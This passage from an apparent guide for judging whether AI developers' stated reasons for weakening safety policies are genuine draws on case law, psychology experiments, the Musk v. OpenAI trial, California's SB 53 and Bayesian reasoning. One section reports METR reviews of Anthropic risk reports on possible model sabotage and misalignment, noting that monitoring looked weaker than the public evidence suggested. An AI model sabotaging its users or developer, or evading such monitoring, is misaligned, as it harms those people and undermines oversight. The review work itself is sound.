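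A company's main reason can also change while a decision remains in force. Suppose Larkfield suspends outside testing because the laboratory had a security breach. The laboratory fixes the problem within three months, but Larkfield keeps the suspension because a launch is near. Its stated reason was honest, but it is no longer why the tests are suspended. When any suspension or "interim" measure outlasts its stated reason, the observer should therefore ask again why it is in place.

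### One change under five standards

Suppose Larkfield's board minutes leak. They show that the directors spent most of their meeting on the three test reports and sincerely thought the outside tests were redundant. Several directors added that they needed the month for the launch, and this helped persuade the board. For comparison, we can treat the wish to launch sooner as a forbidden motive, like race in a discrimination case.

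The table gives the result in two situations. In one, nobody can tell whether the board would have dropped the tests without the launch. In the other, an earlier draft shows that it probably would have dropped them anyway.

| Standard | Nobody can tell | It probably would have |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision anyway (*Mt. Healthy*) | Critics win | Larkfield wins |
| Motivating factor (*Price Waterhouse*, as Congress changed the rule) | Critics win | Critics win, but with a smaller remedy |
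| But-for cause (*Gross*, *Nassar*) | Larkfield wins | Larkfield wins |
| Contributing factor (*Murray*) | Critics win | Critics win |
| Main purpose (*Merabishvili*) | Larkfield wins | Larkfield wins |

Two observers could therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, so they should say which question they are answering.

The best way to judge whether Larkfield's official account was complete is to ask whether the launch helped cause the decision, because readers who see only one reason will usually assume there was no other important one. Asking whether the board would have dropped the tests without the launch is more useful for predicting what Larkfield will do next. If the launch made the difference, Larkfield might bring back the tests when no rival is close, but if the board would have dropped them anyway, it probably won't.

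Asking what the main purpose was helps show how serious an omission was. If the directors had been concerned mainly with the launch and only slightly influenced by the redundancy of the tests, the stated reason would not strictly be a pretext, because it did play a part. But giving only that minor reason would be much more misleading than giving the main reason and leaving out a minor one.

If the evidence shows that the launch played a part but not whether it made the difference, the observer should say exactly that.

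### When the final decision-maker is sincere

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the person who fired Vincent Staub had no hidden motive. Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his absences for training and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". She gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. Mulally's boss, who was also hostile to Staub's military service, later reported him for ignoring the warning. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, reviewed his file and fired him. Staub told her that Mulally had made up the charge, but Buck did not ask Mulally about it.

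An appeals court ruled for the hospital because Buck had looked into the facts herself. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee fired, and helps bring the firing about. The employer can escape liability if its own investigation leads to the firing for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's actions, but merely holding an investigation is not enough. Justice Alito agreed with the result but would also have cleared an employer whose decision-maker was warned of possible bias, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute the information.

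Suppose Larkfield's head of sales wants an early launch and prepares a one-page summary of the three test reports for the board, leaving out the flaw that the staff had missed. The directors read the summary and vote to drop the tests because they sincerely think the tests are redundant. Judging Larkfield only by its directors' reasons would miss the most important fact, that someone who wanted the launch had selected their evidence. The observer should report both the directors' sincerity and the head of sales's influence. If the directors had also read the full reports and still voted the same way, that influence would matter much less.

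In *Staub*, Mulally wanted Staub fired and acted to bring it about. To apply the case to a policy change, the observer needs evidence that the person who drafted the change distorted information to get it approved. It isn't enough that the drafter stood to gain, because almost everyone at an AI company benefits from faster launches.

### When people are wrong about their own reasons

Brennan's imaginary question to the employer assumes that people who answer truthfully will answer correctly. Psychologists have found that they often don't.

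In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

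Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that this experiment proves less than it seems to. The shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right, and may really have felt that the last pair was the best. In that case they reported their judgement accurately but did not know what had influenced it. Larkfield's directors may likewise be accurately reporting that they found the tests redundant, without realising that the launch had made them easier to persuade.

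Melvin Snyder and colleagues found a way to detect a hidden motive without asking about it. In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), they had people choose one of two screens to watch a film on. Someone was already sitting in front of each screen, and one of the two appeared to be disabled. When both screens showed the same film, 58% of participants sat with the disabled person. When the films were different, only 17% did. The experimenters varied which film was on which screen, so a preference for one film could not explain the difference. Some people apparently wanted to avoid the disabled person, but did so only when they could attribute the choice to their taste in films.

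In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. 75% of participants chose the better-educated candidate when that was the man, but only 43% did when it was the woman. The share who ranked education as the most important qualification also fell, from 50% to 22%. Because either qualification is a respectable reason to hire someone, the researchers could detect the bias only by comparing the groups, not from any one participant's explanation.

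Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), but the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

People also protect a convenient belief by not looking at the evidence. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each, and 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants had to click a free button to see what the stranger would receive, and about 44% did not click it. This resembles the chief executive who has the full test report but chooses not to open it.

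### How far the experiments apply

Some of these findings have held up in related experiments. In 1983, William Bernstein and colleagues reused the two-film design and found that men were more likely to sit beside an attractive woman when the choice of film gave them an excuse. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues combined many experiments on avoiding information and found that about 40% of participants chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others.

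But Snyder's groups were small, and the stakes in all these experiments were low. Attitudes to women in construction may also have changed since 2004, so a new experiment might not find the same preference for men. None of the experiments involved a board of directors, whose members might correct one another's wishful thinking or reinforce it.

Snyder's experiments also could not identify which people had used the film as an excuse. They showed that having an excuse changed the group's behaviour, but when the films were different, some people who sat away from the disabled person probably did prefer the other film. An observer judging one company's revision has the harder task of explaining a single decision, and has much less data.

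### Testing for convenience

If Larkfield published every email and its directors testified under oath, the evidence might show that every director believed the tests were redundant. That would rule out a pretext, but it would not show that the directors would have found the same three reports convincing if the reports had supported delay.

Asking the directors about this would not help much, since they may not know. An observer cannot run an experiment on Larkfield, but can look for past decisions in which a similar argument pointed the other way. Suppose three tests of Larkfield's safeguards against cyberattacks each found a small flaw, and Larkfield refused to lengthen those tests, saying that three results were too few to prove anything. Larkfield would then have accepted three results as enough to justify moving faster but not enough to justify delay. Norton found a similar shift in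 the importance of education.

A company may have an innocent reason for shifting its standard of proof once, but if it keeps shifting it in its own favour, motivated reasoning becomes the more likely explanation.

Uhlmann and Cohen's result suggests that observers should also give more credit to reasons that meet conditions set in advance. If Larkfield's original framework had said that it would drop outside testing after five tests in a row found nothing new, its directors would have had less room to decide that three were enough. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk would have been better evidence of sincerity if it had published them a year before using them to stop tracking persuasion.

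### Wording the verdict

"Dishonest" is too vague for these cases because it could describe a lie, an omission or wishful thinking. More precise terms make clear what the observer has found.

| Verdict | What the evidence must show | How to put it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The stated reason did not influence the people who decided. | "Larkfield said it dropped the tests because they were redundant. Its emails show that this was not the reason." |
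| Incomplete | The stated reason was real, but another important reason helped cause the decision and the official account left it out. | "Larkfield did think the tests were redundant, but it also wanted to launch sooner and did not say so." |
| Sincere but convenient | The people who decided believed the stated reason, but their interests affected how they came to believe it. | "Larkfield's directors believed the tests were redundant, but they relied on a kind of evidence that they had rejected when it favoured delay." |

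In this table, "false" refers to the motive. If a company was only wrong about the facts, the observer should say that instead. A false reason is a pretext only if the people who gave it knew it was not their own reason.

The observer should use "sincere but convenient" only with evidence that the company's interests affected its reasoning, such as a shifting standard of proof or a refusal to look at unwelcome evidence. Without that, the right word is "sincere", because honest companies also make profitable decisions for good reasons. Used more loosely, the phrase could easily become an insult for any decision that saves money.

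A verdict can combine these terms. If Larkfield's directors convinced themselves that the tests were redundant and also knowingly left the launch out of the announcement, their account was both convenient and incomplete.

Observers often know only that a company had another possible motive. In that case, it is accurate to write something like, "The launch gave Larkfield another reason to drop the tests, but no public evidence shows whether it affected the decision."

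## Obtaining internal records and legally accountable explanations

If the launch affected Larkfield's decision, the proof is probably in emails and minutes that Larkfield does not want to publish. Such records sometimes come out through lawsuits, employees, outside reviewers and regulators. A few laws also now penalise companies for misleading statements about safety, which gives observers somewhat more reason to rely on what companies say.

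### Private notes in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI exposed an unusual amount of the company's private correspondence. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 Musk sued, alleging that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they secretly planned otherwise. The case raised the question of whether leaders' statements matched their private thinking, which also arises when a developer changes its safety policy.

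In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were running a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that these notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" and left the question for trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

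OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the next lines of the notes, Brockman works out what to tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI argues that Brockman was deciding not to make a promise he might break. Musk had wanted the others to accept formal terms, including two more board seats for him, and OpenAI says they never did.

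That is a plausible reading of the line about lying, but it is harder to reconcile with a later line. There, Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", though he was imagining a future fight over converting to a for-profit company. He also kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

Both sides chose which passages to quote. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but in the full sentence he was asking how to turn it into "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some kind of for-profit company. OpenAI's version of the November notes has a gap in the middle. An observer should read what comes before and after a damaging line and find out who selected it. If only the extract is public, the observer should describe it as an extract.

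When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, it said the new structure would help it raise capital while still serving its mission. The court record supports this, since the founders had worried in 2017 that donations would never be enough. But in his notes that September, Brockman also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The stated reason was almost certainly real, and at least one founder had a personal reason as well. The notes give only one founder's thoughts, more than a year before the announcement, and do not show that his wish for money helped cause the decision. OpenAI did disclose that employees and investors could earn a capped return, so readers could see that insiders stood to gain.

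A lawsuit can also obtain evidence from people outside the company and uncover documents that outsiders didn't know to ask for. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in a 2018 email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The court also made Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, hand over a memo about Brockman that the board had read before it fired Altman in 2023, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

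### What the trial left undecided

The three-week trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*, 2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

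The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI's leaders were honest, nor do the notes prove fraud. Even with all this evidence, much depended on whom to believe. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had appeared.

Observers also cannot count on a lawsuit to make internal records public. Brockman's notes took more than eight years to become public, and only because Musk had the money and the legal right to sue. The judge held that Musk, as a donor, could try to enforce the purpose of his gifts. Someone who had only read Larkfield's framework and believed it would have no such claim.

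### Had the lawyers cleared GPT-4 Turbo?

The trial also produced testimony about a stated reason that an insider could easily check. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Keach Hagey had reported the story in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, including that Murati found out by asking the company's top lawyer, who told her he had said no such thing. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and alleged that Altman released the model without a safety review. But Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert witness to assume this, so the exchange is not evidence that it happened.

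Under cross-examination, Altman answered general questions about his honesty, but reports of his testimony mention no specific denial of Murati's account. She gave it under oath, and it matches what Hagey had reported a year earlier. But she now runs a rival AI company, and the jury never considered whether she was right. The evidence favours her claim that the lawyers had not cleared the model. It is weaker on whether Altman lied or misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

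This was an excuse given to a colleague a month before OpenAI had a public safety framework, not an explanation for revising one. But Murati's way of checking it is useful. "The lawyers said we don't need the tests" can be checked by asking the lawyers, unlike a judgement such as "The tests add little". An observer should look for similarly checkable claims in a company's explanation, such as that the board consulted a trust or that an outside expert agreed. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, and the group's members know whether that was their finding.

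If a developer says it changed its policy on legal advice, that is the hardest reason for an outsider to check, because a company can normally keep its lawyers' advice secret. It generally loses that protection if it relies on the advice to defend itself in court.

Reading the transcript of important testimony also helps, because a news report can blame the wrong person. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Murati accuses Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* identifies Musk as the person creating chaos. The first account is probably right, since it quotes her at greater length.

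### What employees can safely report

Few employees will describe a private conversation with their chief executive unless a court makes them or the law protects them. California's SB 53, the law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

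Suppose Larkfield's head of safety knows that the launch was the real reason for dropping the outside tests. The change was lawful, so there may be no breach to report unless the published explanation was illegal. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes the story to a journalist. It would not cover a sales manager who saw the chief executive's email, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities.

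Some companies have gone further on their own. In February 2026, the month it adopted version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic internally introduced an updated policy on reporting RSP breaches and protecting those who report them. It published the policy in March. The policy adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about possible violations, which should help someone who has noticed something odd but doesn't want to accuse a colleague. But giving a misleading reason for changing the RSP does not obviously violate it, and an internal report does not by itself inform anyone outside the company.

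If an AI company lists its shares on a stock exchange, its employees also gain the legal protection that Trevor Murray relied on against UBS. It covers reports of suspected fraud against shareholders, so it would help an employee who thought the company had misled investors about its safety policy.

When a former employee speaks publicly, the observer should ask what that person saw or heard directly. "I was in the meeting when the chief executive said we needed the month" is evidence of the chief executive's reason, while "Everyone knew it was about the launch" is mostly evidence of what the staff believed.

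### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

A company can also show its records to an outside reviewer who publishes conclusions without publishing the records. METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic, mostly of the company's reports on the risks from its own models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and listed the public evidence it had used separately from the private evidence Anthropic had shared. For a later review of the company's arguments about automated AI research, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version, and promised another update if Anthropic's final public text differed in a way that affected its opinion.

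In October 2026, METR reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

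Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with METR about the level of risk but been too confident in the monitoring. The episode also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company let METR see evidence that made its own safeguards look worse.

Reviewers can also tell readers whether the secret material matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer who had read Larkfield's board minutes could make a similar statement: "Nothing we saw conflicts with the reason Larkfield published." The public would then learn whether the minutes conflicted with the published reason, and Larkfield could keep them private.

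These METR reviews assessed risk and did not examine why a company changed its framework. A reviewer also usually sees only what the company chooses to provide, and may want to please the company to be invited back. Anthropic reduced that incentive in April 2026, when version 3.2 of its RSP gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic could also let the Trust choose someone to compare the official reasons for a major revision with the internal record.

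### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can require companies to provide information for general studies. It can then use what it learns to open investigations or assist existing ones, according to a Claims Journal (2025) article on an earlier FTC study of chatbots. The agency had been investigating OpenAI over consumer protection since 2023.

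In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, it sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states were also investigating OpenAI.

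Agencies open investigations to find out whether something is wrong, so an investigation is not evidence of dishonesty. The FTC may also never need to ask about motives, because its usual test treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company meant no harm. If Larkfield kept advertising outside testing after dropping it, the FTC could act without knowing why Larkfield dropped it.

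Executives might still reveal their reasons under questioning, but the public might not find out. The FTC generally keeps subpoenaed records confidential, and outsiders tend to see them only if the agency files a complaint or the case reaches court. If the FTC quietly closes an investigation, that does not mean it found that the company told the truth.

### Laws that require an explanation

Three sets of rules deal directly with how a company must explain a revision.

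| Rule | What the company must do | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" | A definition of "material modification", and any duty to list the changes |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Keep a changelog describing how and why it updated the framework, with a version number and date, and give each update to the EU's AI Office | A general duty to show the public the changelog |
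| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish its framework and, much as in California, justify material changes | Like California's law, any duty to list the changes |

California lets a company wait up to a month after a change to publish its justification, and critics may already have attacked the change by then. An observer should therefore check whether the company had given the same reason earlier.

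"Justification" is also ambiguous. Larkfield could give a justification, in the ordinary sense, by arguing that outside tests are redundant, even if that wasn't why it dropped them. The EU code is better on this point, because a company that describes "why" it updated its framework is describing its own reasons. But the code is voluntary, and signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The most candid explanation of a revision may therefore go only to officials.

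SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because both conditions must be met, a company, like the employer in *Smith v. Chrysler*, cannot rely on sincerity alone if it never checked the facts.

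For Larkfield, the result depends on which part of its explanation was false. If the third report listed a flaw that the staff had missed, the claim that the tests had found nothing new was a false statement about how Larkfield manages a catastrophic risk. Executives who never opened the report might have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that they were reasonable. If the tests had found nothing new and the chief executive just wanted the month back, only the stated motive was false. The Attorney General could argue that misstating a motive is also misleading, but the law is less than a year old and that argument is untested.

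Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the companies concerned, though a public finding that one had lied about safety would harm it more. The law does help preserve evidence, because a company that redacts a document it has to publish must explain the redaction in general terms and keep the full version for five years. A later investigation could obtain that version.

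### What directors tell shareholders

American securities law has dealt with false motives for longer. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors urged its minority shareholders to approve a merger that would buy them out at $42 a share. The directors called this a "high" value and a "fair" price. Doris Sandberg, a shareholder, argued that they believed neither claim and had backed the merger to stay on the board.

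The Supreme Court rejected the argument from the bank's side that reasons and opinions are too vague to be false. When directors state a reason, they make two factual claims, one that they acted for that reason and one about its subject, in this case what the shares were worth. The Court pointed out that company records usually contain evidence of directors' reasons, so a court can test both claims.

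But the Court also held that disbelief alone does not make directors liable, and that shareholders must show the statement was also misleading about its subject. The Court feared that people would otherwise sue over nothing more than a director's "unclean heart". Justice Scalia explained in a separate opinion that directors who say they accepted an offer because it was high, when they had another motive, are liable only if the offer was not high and they knew it. Sandberg lost on a separate issue, because the majority owner had enough votes to approve the merger without the minority.

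So if Larkfield told shareholders that it dropped the tests because they were redundant, and they were, this rule would not make it liable for hiding that the launch was its real reason. This limit makes sense for a court awarding damages, since shareholders who received accurate information about the tests may have lost nothing. But it makes the rule less useful to an observer, because it excludes well-argued pretexts, which are the hardest to detect. The first half of the ruling is more useful because it counters the claim that a company's reasons are merely opinions that nobody can check.

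In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had sold shares to the public after stating that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about what it knew or how it had checked, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

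Suppose Larkfield writes in the documents for a share sale, "We believe our own testing is as thorough as an outside laboratory's." If Larkfield had never compared the two, the sentence could be misleading even if every director believed it. One employee's disagreement would not by itself make it misleading, since investors know that companies weigh conflicting views. *Omnicare* therefore gives an observer some reason to expect that a belief stated in a share-offering document has a basis, and a good reason to ask what the company did to check it.

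Disclosures to investors matter more now that AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Condon reported that OpenAI had filed for a public offering days before the states' investigation became known. Such filings include a section on business risks, where a company has a strong incentive to disclose problems it might prefer not to advertise. If Larkfield tells the public that the outside tests were redundant, but tells investors that outside testing had delayed two launches and driven away customers, that is good evidence of a second motive. A general warning that "safety measures may delay our products" is much weaker evidence, because lawyers include such sentences to protect the company against every possibility.

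These rules protect people who buy or hold shares, so a false explanation violates them only if it concerns something a reasonable investor would consider important. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements of principle. In 2017, for example, the Ninth Circuit rejected a lawsuit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had broken, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". A claim based on the words "We put safety first" in a framework would probably fail too. This gives observers another reason to value specific promises, such as "An outside laboratory tests every model for thirty days".

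### A duty to list every change

None of these rules requires a company to list what it changed, and Zhu's count showed how much an explanation can leave out. Zhu therefore proposes adding an enumeration duty to the existing laws, which would require a developer to identify each material change to its commitments as well as justify the revision. A useful list would also show whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. For Larkfield, one entry might read, "We have removed outside testing of our biological-weapons safeguards. Our own staff will do the testing, which is a weaker commitment."

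Some evidence suggests that this would work. Zhu found that companies left fewer changes unmentioned when they published more separate items about a revision. Whether they labelled these a changelog or wrote them as continuous prose mattered less, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. A list also takes little work to produce, because the people drafting a new version usually know which promises they are rewriting. Anyone can check it against the old and new texts.

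Companies could still argue about which changes are material. California's law applies the term to the framework as a whole, so a company might decide that ten small weakenings do not add up to a material modification. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining a material change for each commitment, as Zhu does. Important changes might also be hard to spot among trivial ones in a very long list, though grouping the weakenings together would largely prevent that.

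If the law required a company to list every safety promise it had weakened, the company would have to look for every weakening before publishing, and an important omission would be much harder to explain as an oversight. At present, a company that fails to mention a weakened promise may simply have written a careless changelog. A complete list would not reveal anyone's motives, but it would be more useful if each entry named who approved the change and when.

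## Step seven: weigh the evidence and state a verdict

Without internal records, an observer usually has several weak, conflicting pieces of evidence. For example, Larkfield dropped the outside tests suspiciously close to a launch, but it has given the same reason for months. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines evidence like this into a single estimate of the probability that the stated reason was the real one. The estimate is only as good as the judgements that go into it, but the calculation shows which of them matter.

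### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that, before considering the evidence, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkfield's stated reason was a pretext and a 70% chance that it was sincere. "Sincere" here covers everything short of a pretext, including incomplete explanations and motivated reasoning. The observer's prior odds of a pretext are 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

For each piece of evidence, the observer estimates how probable it would be if the stated reason were a pretext and how probable it would be if the reason were sincere. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours pretext, a ratio below 1 favours sincerity, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

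posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the updated estimate. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

The observer needs to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the stated reasons were real and how likely it would be if they were not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who cites a child's rocking back and forth as evidence that the child's parents abused them, because only 3% of non-abused children rock. But if only 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is not evidence of abuse.

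A related mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of the explanation. For example, the 4% chance in step six that a randomly timed revision would fall just before the deadline doesn't mean there is only a 4% chance that Larkfield was sincere.

To estimate how probable the evidence would be if Larkfield was sincere, the observer needs a specific account of what happened, for example that the executives read three test reports and decided the tests were a waste of money. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, similarly argues that the defence in a trial should offer a real alternative explanation, not just answer "not guilty".

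### An example with three pieces of evidence

Suppose the observer knows three things. Larkfield made the change less than two weeks before the outside tests would have begun. It has given the same reason ever since. Its changelog didn't mention that it would also stop publishing the testers' findings, a related weakening. The inputs in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Evidence | Probability if a pretext | Probability if sincere | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of pretext |
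|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Change just before the rule would apply | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Same reason for months | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Weakening left out of the changelog | 70% | 55% | 1.27 | 0.82 | 45% |

The timing ratio is only 3 because honest companies also tend to change rules late. The resulting probability of a pretext is 45%, so the observer should not say that Larkfield's reason was probably a pretext. Much of the remaining 55% may be motivated reasoning or omission, so that figure is not the chance that Larkfield told the whole truth.

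### Why common signs prove little

The omission from the changelog raised the estimate by only six percentage points, because sincere companies often leave things out too. If Larkfield had announced the weakening, the ratio would have been 30% ÷ 45%, or 0.67, and the estimate would have fallen to 30%.

Real figures suggest this ratio cannot be very high. Zhu found that companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings. Suppose 30% of weakenings come with a pretext and companies never fully announce those. For the total to reach 70%, companies would also have to fail to fully announce 57% of their sincere weakenings. The ratio would then be 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75, even with assumptions this unfavorable to companies.

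The three ratios for Larkfield multiply to about 1.9. Forensic scientists work with much larger ratios. *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) describes a proposed standard under which an expert can call a ratio of 2,000 "strong support". An observer of AI companies will rarely find evidence that strong, but some internal evidence could come closer. An email in which Larkfield's chief executive asks for a respectable argument might be twenty times as likely if the stated reasons were a pretext, which would raise the estimated probability of pretext from 45% to 94%.

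### Counting the same fact twice

Larkfield changed its rule six weeks before a launch, and the launch date determined when the outside tests were due. An observer who has already counted the tests' due date would count one fact twice by giving the launch timing a ratio of 3 as well. This mistake would raise the estimate from 45% to 71%.

A California prosecutor made this mistake in the 1960s. Witnesses to a robbery had described an interracial couple in a yellow convertible. The man had a beard and a moustache, and the woman had a blonde ponytail. A mathematician multiplied assumed probabilities for six such features and calculated that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because some of the features tend to occur together, such as beards and moustaches, so they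 were not independent.

The observer should judge how probable each new fact would be given the facts already counted. Larkfield's board approved the change by email, which might deserve a ratio of 2 on its own. But boards facing a deadline often hurry, whatever their reasons for the change, so if the observer has already counted the timing, the email vote might deserve only 1.2.

It is often hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* describes a calculation about Lucia de B., a Dutch nurse convicted of murdering patients. The calculation started from a 1 in 100,000 chance that she was guilty and treated the pieces of evidence as independent. It ended with odds of guilt of about 8.75 to 1, a probability of about 90%, but the Dutch courts later cleared her.

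A safer method, which Lazic allows, is to judge related facts as a group. The observer would give all the facts about Larkfield's timing a single ratio. The same applies to evidence in Larkfield's favour, so five employees repeating the company's announcement would count as one piece of evidence.

### Choosing the starting estimate

Nobody knows how often AI companies give pretexts for changing their safety policies, because internal evidence has settled almost no disputes about these changes. Court cases are a poor guide to the frequency, since people mostly sue when they already suspect a pretext.

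If the observer gives every possible explanation an equal chance, the probability of each depends on how many the observer lists. Pretext gets 50% if the only other explanation listed is sincerity, but 25% if the observer also lists incomplete explanations and motivated reasoning.

Another approach is to look at similar cases, but it is not obvious which cases are similar. When American prosecutors wanted to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on earlier trips, they used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he could have been compared with other toll collectors. Smugglers were clearly the more relevant group, but the choice is harder for Larkfield. It could be compared with other companies revising their safety policies, with companies about to launch a product, or with its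 own record of keeping promises.

The observer can instead try several starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | With the three pieces of evidence | With the chief executive's email as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 81% |
| 30% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 66% | 97% |

With only the three weak pieces of evidence, the verdict depends heavily on the observer's starting estimate, which would have to be above 82% to reach 90%. With the email, all three starting estimates lead to roughly the same conclusion. Strong evidence also makes the starting estimate matter less in court. In an American paternity case, *State v. Boyd*, an expert testified that only one in 1,121 unrelated men would match the child's genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that any starting estimate above about 0.8% would then give at least a 90% chance that the defendant was the father.

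Observers should choose a range for their starting estimate before they look at the evidence, use the same range for every company, and publish it. They should also keep any evidence they plan to weigh later out of that estimate. Someone who starts at 50% because Larkfield has twice weakened rules before a launch should not count those two occasions again as evidence.

A high starting estimate is never enough for a verdict. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A randomly chosen spectator probably sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against that spectator on that basis alone. Similarly, even if most companies' explanations were pretexts, an accusation against Larkfield would need evidence specific to the company.

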